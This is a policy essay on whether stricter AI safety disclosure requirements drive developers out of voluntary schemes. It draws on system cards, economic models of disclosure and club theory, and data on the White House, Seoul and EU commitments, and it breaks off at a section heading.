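# Do Stricter Safety Disclosure Requirements Reduce Voluntary Participation by AI Developers?

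## What do AI developers disclose about safety, and what counts as taking part?

Companies that develop advanced AI models publish documents describing which dangerous abilities they tested for, what they found and which safeguards they added. The law now requires some of this disclosure, but much of it rests on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law obliges a company to make and that it can usually drop with few consequences. Researchers and governments have asked for more detailed safety reports that can be compared across companies. Whether such requests lead companies to refuse, withdraw or disclose less is an open question.

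### System cards and safety frameworks

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Cards from the leading companies are long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, with chapters ranging from cyberattack skills to the model's apparent welfare. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is organized differently, with separate parts on the company's own use of the model, biology, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to speed up AI research.

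For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company treats the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) but not to help develop new ones (CB-2). Anthropic placed it below CB-2 because its test results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below that level remained. The company therefore released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards it had put on two earlier models.

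The levels CB-1 and CB-2 come from the company's safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company writes the framework in advance, then reports in the card how it applied the policy to a particular model. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted 12 companies with a published framework. All 12 frameworks cover safeguards on released models, some kind of oversight and a process for updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new protections. Only seven include an intention to test models in a way that brings out their full abilities.

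OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for each type of risk, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development. OpenAI rated its current flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to a passage reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Ratings like these also affect how OpenAI uses its models internally. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the previous flagship, OpenAI reported pausing internal work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet the new safeguards.

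Several schemes call for these documents or the information in them. In the White House commitments of 2023, companies made eight promises, including to report publicly on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests. The G7's International Code of Conduct for developers of advanced AI is also voluntary. Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024 agreed to publish a safety framework. Developers may sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet the EU's AI Act. California's Senate Bill 53 sets a mandatory minimum of disclosure for every covered company, whatever it has volunteered. Outside researchers also score companies on how much they disclose.

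### Why two biology tests may not match

A reader can learn from a single card what a company concluded about its model. A customer choosing between two models, or an official trying to find out whose safeguards lag behind, also needs to know whether both companies would have reached the same conclusion about the same model. Biology, which most developers test, shows how hard that is to establish.

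The companies' thresholds differ. Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High both concern help for people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind measures extra harm against a baseline without generative AI. Anthropic's definition names no baseline. A model could therefore reach one company's threshold but not another's, even if the companies agreed about what it can do.

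The tasks differ too. For known weapons, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two long virology tasks, a set of multiple-choice virology questions with images, and a test of whether it could evade the screening that DNA-synthesis companies carry out. The biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) include ProtocolQA Open-Ended and TroubleshootingBench. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) collects others that OpenAI added for GPT-6.2. In one, the model must predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 results that academics have not yet published. Anthropic and OpenAI share at least one test title, on predicting how altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy will package, but readers can't tell from the title which version of the model took the test or what score would cause concern.

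Anthropic's pass marks inform its judgment of a model's risk but don't settle it. Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 on the long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the multiple-choice questions, the model scored 0.58 against a mark of 0.221, the average for human experts. It fell well short of the mark on DNA screening. From these results and other evidence, Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" the CB-1 threshold. OpenAI had not yet set a threshold for concern for a simulated laboratory test of GPT-6.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who reviews system cards at length, made a similar complaint about Anthropic's newest models. He wrote that the biology results had gone up, but readers could not tell how high a number would have triggered the next threshold.

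Readers are least likely to notice differences in elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out what a model can do. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests score badly on dangerous tasks, so Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, shows how much the choice of version matters. SecureBio tested several variants of OpenAI's model on evading DNA screening. With OpenAI's biology filters switched off, the first variant refused 2.1% of requests. An updated variant, again with the filters off, refused every request, as did the variants with full safeguards. A variant without any biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the task. An accurate report on GPT-6.2 Astra could give either the 100% refusal rate or the 69.8% score, leaving readers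 with very different impressions of the model.

Even a small technical change to a test can reorder results. When Anthropic updated its version of the multiple-choice virology test, it reran two older models. Claude Opus 5 had beaten Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version, but Mythos 5 led by 0.59 to 0.55 on the new one. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, which is reasonable if the question is whether either model outperforms human experts, but anyone using the scores to rank the models would get a different order.

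SecureBio's virology results can be compared across developers because it runs the same test on each model, leaves out refused answers in the same way, and plots every score against one expert baseline of 21.6%. On that chart, the GPT-6.2 Astra variants score between about 59% and 62%, close to Claude Opus 5.5.

### Rigor, comparability and breadth

Rigor is how much developers must do to meet a reporting requirement, in detail, method and outside checking. Outside checks vary in how independent they are of the developer. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, under an unpaid agreement, and wrote a summary for the system card. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. SecureBio took suggestions from OpenAI on how to get the best performance out of OpenAI's model, but it kept control of its own methods and published a separate report. Either arrangement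 would satisfy a requirement for "external testing" alone, while a more rigorous requirement might specify who has the final say over the text.

Comparability is the degree to which reports from different companies answer the same questions in the same way. A rigorous report can still be hard to compare with others. The card for Mythos 5.1 includes the scoring rubrics that its expert reviewers used, but it gives readers little help in comparing the model with OpenAI's. OpenAI warns that even scores from its own earlier cards should generally not be treated as directly comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets keep changing. By contrast, a one-page form could require every developer to state its score on the same virology test, the model version it used, the safeguards it switched off and the tester's name. The form would contain little detail, and a company could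 complete it without investigating more deeply, but readers could compare the answers. A regulator can therefore raise rigor without improving comparability, or standardize a form that asks for less than the best companies already publish.

Breadth is the share of relevant developers that take part, by number or by importance. A scheme with 30 members that lacks the developer of the most capable model may cover less of the risk than a scheme with five members that includes it. Breadth also depends on which companies count as relevant. Sixteen companies signed the White House commitments, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, notes that some of them largely do not develop models. Including such companies raises the number of signatories without adding more of the developers whose disclosures matter most.

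### Four ways participation can shrink

A company that refuses to join is missing from the list of signatories, so researchers can identify refusals only if they also have a list of the developers that could have signed.

A company that has joined can leave. An announced departure lowers the number of signatories unless another company signs in the same period, so comparing lists of signatories is safer than comparing totals.

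A company can also remain a signatory but report selectively, by leaving out, delaying or blurring unfavorable information. The list of signatories won't show this, but the reports may. A test may be missing from the latest card, the gap between a model's release and its card may grow, or an adjective may replace a number. Each of these can have an innocent explanation. Anthropic plans to drop its DNA-screening test because it doubts that the scores reflect real-world success, and OpenAI retired two security tests that recent models had saturated. OpenAI also withheld the findings of an exercise in which experts tried to draw new biological threats out of GPT-6.2, saying that publishing them could itself be dangerous. Cards also change after publication, so anyone measuring disclosure has to record which version they read. Within three weeks of releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had added to its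 account of the limits of its alignment tests and corrected a set of health scores.

A company's silence is hard to interpret for the same reason. Wang and colleagues scored the 16 White House signatories using only what the companies had published, and 11 of them got zero for protecting their model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model. A zero meant that the researchers had not found sufficient public evidence, so a company with that score might have guarded its weights well without disclosing how.

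Finally, companies can get the requirement weakened, either by pressing a scheme's organizers for easier terms or by rewriting their own framework. Membership then holds steady or may even grow, and the change shows only when someone compares the old text with the new, which takes judgment. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's framework. In the version that METR quoted in December 2025, the upper weapons threshold covered substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs". By September 2026 it covered a model that could stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. It is not obvious which threshold a model would reach first.

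A count of signatories therefore captures refusals and departures but misses other forms of reduced participation. For example, twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul commitments, but six of them had not published a safety framework as of March 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

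### Why a fall after a tightening proves little

Suppose a scheme starts requiring outside testing in the spring and three members have left by the autumn. The new requirement may have driven them out, but so may other changes over the same months. A rival may have released a stronger model, leaving members less time to write reports, or a new government may have lost interest in the scheme. The White House commitments outlasted the administration that secured them, but the executive order on AI from the same period did not, and companies could reasonably have concluded that nobody was checking any more.

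Laws also make participation harder to count. The White House signatories said they intended to keep their promises until regulations covering the same issues came into force. A company that stops referring to its promise once such a law applies is doing what it said it would, but in a table of participants it appears to have left. The law may also increase the number of participants, if companies that must publish a framework anyway see no extra burden in signing a voluntary scheme that asks for one.

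Models are also becoming more capable, which could make safety reports vaguer even without stricter disclosure requirements. Companies have more unfavorable results to report as capabilities grow, and better security reasons to withhold some of them. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement.

Participation can also affect how strict the requirements are. Organizers may tighten a scheme because its members already meet the higher standard, so nobody leaves and the tightening looks harmless. They may also decide against tightening it because an important member has threatened to leave, and membership figures would not show the effect of that threat.

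When Wang and colleagues studied the White House commitments, they could not tell from public information whether companies had changed their behavior or were doing what they would have done without signing. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did for each part. Participation rates are also hard to interpret because there are so few developers. With 20 signatories, one departure lowers the rate by five percentage points.

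Better evidence would come from comparing companies that faced the new requirement with similar companies that did not, under the same market and political conditions. A company's stated reason for leaving is also useful, with some caution, because it is easier to blame burdensome rules than to admit bad results.

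## Why might stricter reporting drive companies away?

According to one well-known economic argument, a company with something to hide gains nothing by staying silent, so stricter reporting should not drive companies away. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated it with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may leave the label vague or blank but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples later. If the seller promises "at least six" apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the label is blank, they conclude that the box is empty. So the seller does best by printing the true number, however low it is.

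When there are many firms, disclosure spreads from the best firms to the worse ones. Suppose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers value any silent firm at the average quality of all silent firms. At first that average is 50, so every firm above 50 gains by disclosing. The remaining firms average 25, so those above 25 disclose too, and the process continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain. Economists call this unraveling. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a salesman and a buyer with "extreme skepticism", who assumes the salesman withholds only what is very unfavorable.

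If customers and officials assumed the worst possible score for any developer that refused to publish its biology score, organizers could tighten a voluntary scheme without losing members, and a law requiring disclosure would add nothing.

### What has to be true for silence to fail

The argument depends on several strong assumptions, which the review *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists. Quality must be measurable on a single scale, and buyers must all value it alike and be willing to pay something for any improvement. Firms must know their own quality, and buyers must know how quality varies across the market and draw the right conclusion when a firm discloses nothing. Disclosure must be free, and firms must not react strategically to one another. Grossman and Milgrom also assumed that buyers can check whatever a seller tells them, and Milgrom assumed that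 buyers can detect when a seller is withholding information.

AI safety doesn't fit these conditions well. A developer may have strong safeguards against biological misuse and weak ones against cyberattacks, so outsiders can't rank companies on one scale. Developers also have imperfect knowledge of their own models, because test results depend on how well testers elicit a model's capabilities. Outsiders can't always tell a developer that never ran a test from one that ran it and disliked the result. A developer with bad results can therefore stay silent without outsiders assuming the worst.

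Strict rules may even reduce how much companies know. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work in which firms that must disclose everything they find respond by looking for less. Their example is a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish them all. Similarly, an AI developer required to publish every dangerous-capability test could run fewer tests, and its reports would still look complete.

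Buyers also have to notice when a company is silent. Suppose disclosure is free, but a quarter of buyers assume that any silent firm is average, with a quality of 50, while the rest reason correctly. Firms below 20 will now stay silent. The buyers who reason correctly value them at 10, the true average of the silent firms, and the others value them at 50, so the average valuation is 20. A firm with a quality of 15 would be valued at 15 if it disclosed and at 20 if it stayed silent.

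Even a buyer who notices everything may not have time to absorb it. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts. The salesman reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst fact reported. Few customers will read a 200-page system card, so the developer can similarly choose which results to put in the summary. A requirement that specifies which results to report would remove that choice without lengthening the report.

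Even companies with good results may have reasons not to disclose them. Cigarette makers, including those whose cigarettes were less harmful, all resisted disclosing the long-term harm of smoking because the information could reduce demand for every brand. An AI developer with comparatively good results on weapons risk might likewise prefer that the public not dwell on the subject. A company that publishes a good score this year may also feel obliged to publish next year's, which could be worse. This concern is greater for AI developers than for most firms because they release new models so often.

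### How a disclosure cost creates a threshold

Stricter reporting most directly affects the assumption that disclosure is free. Robert Verrecchia, an accounting scholar, dropped that assumption in a 1983 paper about managers who can publish or withhold information that would move their firm's share price. According to *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015), he found that a manager publishes information above a certain threshold of quality and withholds it below, and that the cost of disclosure creates the threshold. Dranove and Jin trace the same idea to slightly earlier work by Grossman and Oliver Hart and by Boyan Jovanovic.

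Suppose firms' quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100 and disclosure costs *c*. A firm of quality *t* that discloses ends up with *t* − *c*. If every firm below *t* stays silent, buyers value a silent firm at the average of that group, *t*/2. A firm at the threshold does equally well either way, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives a threshold of *t* = 2*c*.

When disclosure costs 10, the 20% of firms with a quality below 20 stay silent. At a cost of 25, the silent group grows to the 50% of firms with a quality below 50, and at a cost of 50, no firm gains by disclosing. For example, a firm with a quality of 40 discloses when the cost is 10, because it ends up with 30 by disclosing and 10 by staying silent. When the cost is 25, it stays silent, because it would end up with 15 by disclosing and 25 by staying silent.

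As disclosure becomes more expensive, the firms that stop disclosing are the weakest of those that had been doing so, but they are better than every firm that was already silent. They raise the average quality of the silent group, so buyers value a silent firm at 25 when disclosure costs 25, compared with 10 when it costs 10. The worst firms therefore benefit from a requirement that was meant to expose them.

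A stricter report can also give outsiders more information, which makes silence less attractive. Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, cites a later result of Verrecchia's that more precise information lowers the threshold for disclosure when the cost is fixed, because withholding it harms the firm more. Suppose a vague report lets buyers rate firms only between 25 and 75, while a precise one lets them rate firms from 0 to 100. If either report costs 10, 40% of firms withhold the vague one and 20% withhold the precise one. If the precise report costs 20, 40% withhold it. In this example, a stricter requirement reduces participation only if it raises the cost by a larger proportion than it widens the range of buyers' ratings.

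Jovanovic showed that if firms stay silent only because disclosure is costly, a law that forces them all to disclose wastes resources. That conclusion is less convincing for AI safety than for ordinary products, because his analysis concerns what buyers learn about the goods they pay for, and an AI model that helped someone make a weapon would harm people who never bought it.

### What a safety report costs an AI developer

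The most visible burden is staff time. Researchers have to run the tests, write up the methods and answer outside testers' questions, often in the weeks before a release. A small developer has to do much of the same work as a large one, but with fewer staff and less revenue, so a detailed requirement is harder for it to meet.

Reports can also reveal trade secrets. A full account of how a company got the best performance out of its model may help rivals do the same. Some details could also help attackers, as OpenAI argued about its biological findings. These risks depend on how much detail about methods a rule requires. A rule that every developer publish its score on one standard test would reveal far less.

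Legal risk may deter companies more as outside checks become stricter. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, a study of voluntary environmental programs, Potoski and Prakash (2005) note that external audits can uncover legal violations. Firms may hesitate to commission audits that attorney-client privilege does not cover, because regulators may punish violations that firms themselves disclose. Similarly, an AI developer that commissions an outside test creates a record of what it knew before release, which a regulator or plaintiff could use after an accident.

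An unfavorable comparison with competitors is only sometimes a separate cost of disclosure. In the threshold calculation, the valuation already includes the loss a firm suffers when buyers learn that its quality is low, so adding that loss to *c* would count it twice. A comparison adds a separate cost if the test is unfair to one company's model or if it changes how companies compete. Hotz and Xiao (2009) analyzed the competitive effect in markets where customers care about several features of a product. Better information can make customers more willing to switch, which forces prices down, so even a high-quality firm may withhold information when disclosure is free. Developers could therefore resist comparable reporting even if they had no objection to rigorous reporting.

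### Voluntary schemes as clubs

A company that joins a reporting scheme can gain a shared reputation that it couldn't get by publishing on its own. Potoski and Prakash describe voluntary programs as clubs, a concept they take from the economist James Buchanan. Members' main burden is meeting the program's rules, and in return they share a reputation that outsiders can't claim. One member can benefit from that reputation without leaving less of it for the others.

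Their main example is ISO 14001, an international standard for how companies manage their effects on the environment. Setting up the required system and having an outsider audit it cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility, and firms then paid for yearly audits. In return, a certified facility could advertise its status to customers, neighbors and regulators. A firm that improved its environmental management without joining could not claim the certificate.

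Stricter rules make membership in a voluntary program mean more, but some firms decide that joining is not worth the burden. Coglianese and Nash (2008), in *Government Clubs*, found that US environmental programs with stricter entry requirements had fewer members, even when the rewards were larger. Weak rules let firms join without changing anything and benefit from a reputation that other members have earned, but that reputation loses its value once outsiders learn that membership means little. Strict rules also need enforcement, or firms will join and then ignore them. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), Prakash and Potoski suggest outside audits, publication of the findings and penalties for members that fall short.

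A small example shows how a reporting scheme can lose members as it becomes more rigorous. Suppose ten developers, numbered 1 to 10, would each gain 10 from joining. Joining places a burden of *r* + *i* on developer *i*, where *r* is the scheme's rigor and *i* is the developer's own difficulty in reporting. A developer joins if the gain is at least as large as the burden. Developer 1 joins at any rigor up to 9, while developer 10 joins only if rigor is 0. The number of members is 10 − *r*. Multiplying rigor by membership gives a rough measure of how much reporting the scheme secures. The table also shows what happens if the gain rises to 14.

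| Rigor | Members, gain of 10 | Rigor × members | Members, gain of 14 | Rigor × members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 | 10 | 30 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 9 | 45 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 | 7 | 49 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 45 |

With a gain of 10, the product of rigor and membership peaks at 25, when rigor is 5 and five developers are members. Beyond that point, reports are stricter but too few companies file them. With a gain of 14, the product peaks at 49, when rigor is 7 and seven developers are members. The larger gain also lets organizers raise rigor from zero to 4 without losing any members. Medical journals increased the gain from registering clinical trials when they made registration a condition of publication.

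Stricter reporting drives companies away only if the benefits of joining don't increase as much as the burden. If membership falls after the rules are tightened, the rules may have been too strict or the benefits too small, and membership figures alone aren't enough to tell which.

Multiplying rigor by membership doesn't show which developers are missing. In the example, the developers with the highest numbers leave first, because reporting burdens them most. They could be small companies with little effect on overall risk, or the companies with the most capable models, which have the most to report.

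The best level of rigor depends on which developers would join, not just how many. Suppose each developer's importance equals its number, from 1 to 10. At a gain of 10 and a rigor of 5, half the developers take part, but they account for only 15 of the 55 points of importance. If success is measured as rigor times the members' total importance, instead of rigor times their number, the best level of rigor falls from 5 to 3 or 4. If the order of importance is reversed, so that developer 1 matters most, it rises to 6.

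The product also gives the same score to one developer reporting at a rigor of 9 and nine developers reporting at a rigor of 1, although readers would have nothing to compare the single report with. It leaves out anything published by developers outside the scheme, some of whom may have long system cards of their own.

### The health plans that stopped publishing their scores

The threshold argument predicts that the weakest firms will stop disclosing first. McCormick, Himmelstein, Woolhandler and colleagues (2002) tested that prediction in *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO's Subsequent Public Disclosure*, which followed US health maintenance organizations (HMOs), a type of managed health plan, from 1997 to 1999. The plans could choose whether to submit standardized quality scores to the National Committee for Quality Assurance, which accredits them, and whether the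 committee made those scores public. The scores measured, for example, how many eligible patients had received a mammogram or a childhood vaccine.

Of the 329 health plans that published scores in 1997, 161 had stopped publishing a year later. Of the 292 that published in 1998, 67 stopped the next year. The researchers ranked the plans by their average position on nine measures. After adjusting for the type of plan and how it collected its data, the odds of stopping were 3.6 times as high in the bottom third as in the top third in the first year, and 5.7 times as high in the second. The quality of care differed widely. In the 1997 group, the immunization completion rate for 13-year-olds was 74.7% in the best third of plans on that measure and 32.4% in the worst third.

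Almost half of the original plans stopped publishing, but 130 others began in 1998, so the total fell only from 329 to 292. Published averages could therefore have improved even if care was getting worse. The committee had taken the better scores of the plans that published as a sign that its monitoring worked, but McCormick and colleagues thought the same pattern reflected plans gaming the system.

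Just over half of the plans that withdrew still submitted their scores privately, so the cost of collecting data can't explain most of the withdrawals. The plans more likely feared another low public score and expected little punishment for silence. Until shortly before the study appeared, a plan that refused publication remained fully eligible for accreditation. Patients seldom used quality scores to choose a plan, and many employers offered only one, so there were few of the skeptical buyers that unraveling depends on.

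McCormick and colleagues couldn't see the scores that plans withheld, so they judged each plan by its score from the previous year. They also had no direct evidence of executives' reasons for withholding them. HealthDay's *Worst HMOs Don't Let Public Know Their Flaws* (2002) reported critics' complaint that the data were old. More importantly for AI developers, the researchers did not compare plans under stricter and looser requirements. Their results are good evidence about which firms leave when leaving has few consequences, but they can't show how many more would have left if the committee's requirements had been stricter.

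### Could strict rules attract companies?

Some companies might join a scheme because it is strict. A developer with good safeguards gains little from a certificate that anyone can get, but a certificate with demanding requirements would set that developer apart from less careful rivals. Makers of safer electrical devices gained a similar way to distinguish themselves in 1894, when US fire insurers set up a bureau that tested devices for a fee.

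The club example can account for this if the gain from joining depends on rigor. If each developer gains 6 + 2*r*, the club has 6 + *r* members, so membership rises with rigor until all ten developers have joined at a rigor of 4. If the gain is 10 + *r*/2, membership falls as rigor increases, but half as quickly as it did with a fixed gain. Stricter rules attract members when each increase in rigor raises the gain more than the cost.

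Stricter rules increase the reward for joining a program only if customers, regulators or investors know that the rules have become stricter and care enough to treat members differently. Prakash and Potoski expect the reward to vary with the program's strictness, its sponsor's credibility and how much outside groups helped to write the standards. A strict program run by an organization that nobody trusts might be expensive for its members without bringing them any benefit.

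The wish to stand out can also draw some developers into a strict scheme, but it is less likely to draw in all of them. Potoski and Prakash point out that a club with universal membership does little to distinguish its better members. If every developer joined at a rigor of 4, none would stand out, and the benefit that attracted them would shrink.

Prakash and Potoski found that ISO 14001 certification appealed most to firms with middling environmental records, and less to both leaders and laggards. A plausible explanation is that leaders already had good reputations and laggards would have had to change too much. If AI developers behave similarly, a strict scheme might attract companies that need to reassure business customers, while the best-known developers rely on their existing reputations. The scheme could then gain members but still lack the makers of the most capable models.

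Departures by low scorers fit both predictions. A stricter requirement could drive weak companies out because it is too burdensome, and their departure could then draw strong companies in. To separate the two effects, researchers need to know which companies left, which joined after the requirement tightened, and whether the newcomers had better results than the members that stayed.

### Deep treaties with few members

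Countries face a similar choice when they negotiate treaties. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) argued that when no outside authority can enforce an agreement, many countries will join only if cooperation adds little to what they would achieve separately. When cooperation would add a lot, staying outside is too tempting.

A simple model of this kind shows why. Suppose each unit of pollution that any country cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit. Treaty members count one another's benefits as well as their own, so in a treaty of four, each cuts 4 units at a cost of 8. If one leaves, it cuts 1 unit at a cost of 0.5, saving 7.5. The other three then cut only 3 units each, so total cuts fall by 6 units. The country that left loses 6 in benefits but is still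 better off. In a treaty of three, leaving saves 4 and loses 4, so no member gains by leaving. No treaty with more than three members is stable, even if 100 countries share the pollution.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that a high rate of compliance with a treaty is weak evidence of cooperation, because the treaty may require little more than countries had already planned to do. They called an agreement deep if it takes countries far from what they would have done without it. A reporting scheme that every AI developer signs easily may likewise require little more than developers had already planned.

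The comparison with treaties has a weakness. A country outside a pollution treaty still benefits from cleaner air, while a company outside a club can't use the club's name, which should make strict schemes easier to sustain for companies than for countries. AI safety reporting resembles both cases. Only members gain a reputation for joining, but if their reports make the public more confident in AI generally, developers outside the scheme benefit too.

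Michael Gilligan's *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) is the main reply to the claim that demanding agreements must have few members. Gilligan showed that this trade-off depends on assuming that every member must accept the same obligations. If members can commit to different levels, less willing countries can join without weakening the others' obligations. An AI reporting scheme could similarly require more from the developers with the most capable models, but readers could then compare all the members only on what every developer has to report.

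## Have AI developers refused or left commitments that asked for more?

Since 2023, governments have offered AI developers five main schemes for making safety promises or publishing safety information. They range from a short list of general promises to a detailed code overseen by a regulator, so comparing them gives a rough test of whether developers avoid demanding schemes. Meta refused to sign the most demanding one, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, citing its requirements. But most of Meta's main competitors signed it, and both Meta and Google stayed out of a much looser declaration in Paris in November 2026. Companies have more often joined a scheme and then done less than they promised.

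In the table, a company "stayed out" if it is missing from the list of participants, whether or not anyone invited it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs the website for the Hiroshima reports.

| Scheme | What developers promise or publish | Who checks | Who joined | Who refused or stayed out | Who fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Eight promises on testing, security and public reporting | Nobody assigned | 16 companies | xAI and Mistral stayed out | Companies averaged 53% on evidence up to the end of 2024 |
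| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | A public safety framework | Nobody assigned | 20 companies, up from 16 | DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud stayed out | Eight published no full framework |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework, 2025 | Public answers to a standard questionnaire | Nobody assigned; the OECD publishes the answers | Three of nine leading developers, as of June 2026 | Meta, xAI and Mistral stayed out | No scores |
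| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Safety frameworks, reports on models and reports of serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | More than two dozen companies | Meta refused; xAI signed one chapter of three | Hard to tell, because frameworks go to the AI Office |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Disclosure of risks, some outside testing, findings in a standard format | No common body | Nine or ten companies | Google, Meta and xAI stayed out | Too early to tell |

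### Signing the White House commitments and keeping them

Companies risked little by joining the White House scheme, which had no penalties and nobody assigned to check whether they kept their promises. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Cohere, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

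Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations. Two of the researchers independently scored 16 companies on every indicator, using what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%.

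The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Adding the September group lowers the overall average to 56%, and adding Apple, which signed later, lowers it to 53%. Participation therefore grew as the organizers recruited companies that did less to show they were keeping their promises.

Signing late probably didn't cause the low scores, though, because both 2023 groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fit the promises better. Six of the seven July signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, and averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. Apple's score is harder to interpret because the company had only five months before the cutoff.

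Fourteen of the 16 companies also got full marks on the promise to help people identify AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that generate either. That promise accounted for four of the 30 indicators, so a company could gain up to 13 percentage points without changing anything.

The public reporting scores are the most relevant to disclosure. Every signatory published information about what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. OpenAI, the top scorer, earned no points for reporting its models' limitations or suitable uses. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every type of risk named in the commitments.

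The White House also changed which models the promises covered when the September companies joined. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company well behind the leaders could have signed it and never built a model it covered. The September version required more of such companies because it applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best one. Eight companies signed it anyway, but nobody checked whether they complied, so the extra requirement may have been only a small burden.

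### Twenty signatories, twelve frameworks

Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easier to check because the promised safety frameworks were due before a summit in Paris in February 2025. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024, but *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) reported only four published frameworks that September. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia later signed, bringing the total to 20, and the number of published frameworks rose to 12.

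The six signatories with no framework on METR's list are 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research organization in Abu Dhabi. IBM and Samsung published only partial substitutes. Two of the four late joiners published a framework, compared with ten of the original 16, so the late joiners did not clearly do worse.

Missing the deadline had no formal consequence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, regularly assesses leading developers. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 2026, lists Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) as signatories without a framework, 16 months after the deadline.

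Signatories had also agreed that a framework should set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain how the company would keep risks below them, and commit the company not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do so. Many companies satisfied this outline with very general language.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is a study for SaferAI, a nonprofit that researches how companies manage AI risks. It scores the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria address how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and who is responsible. For example, they cover whether the company defines the most risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and severity of harm, and whether internal auditors have a role.

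Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

For these scores, Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contained a commitment, but did not judge how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. The benchmark is also demanding, because nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their methods.

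Comparing the companies with one another avoids part of that problem. A framework that combined the best practices found across the 12 companies would score 54%, three times the median. Organizers could therefore demand much more without going beyond what at least one developer has already promised. But no company has adopted all of those practices, and the scores don't measure how many would still sign if all of them were required.

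### Meta's refusal of the EU Code

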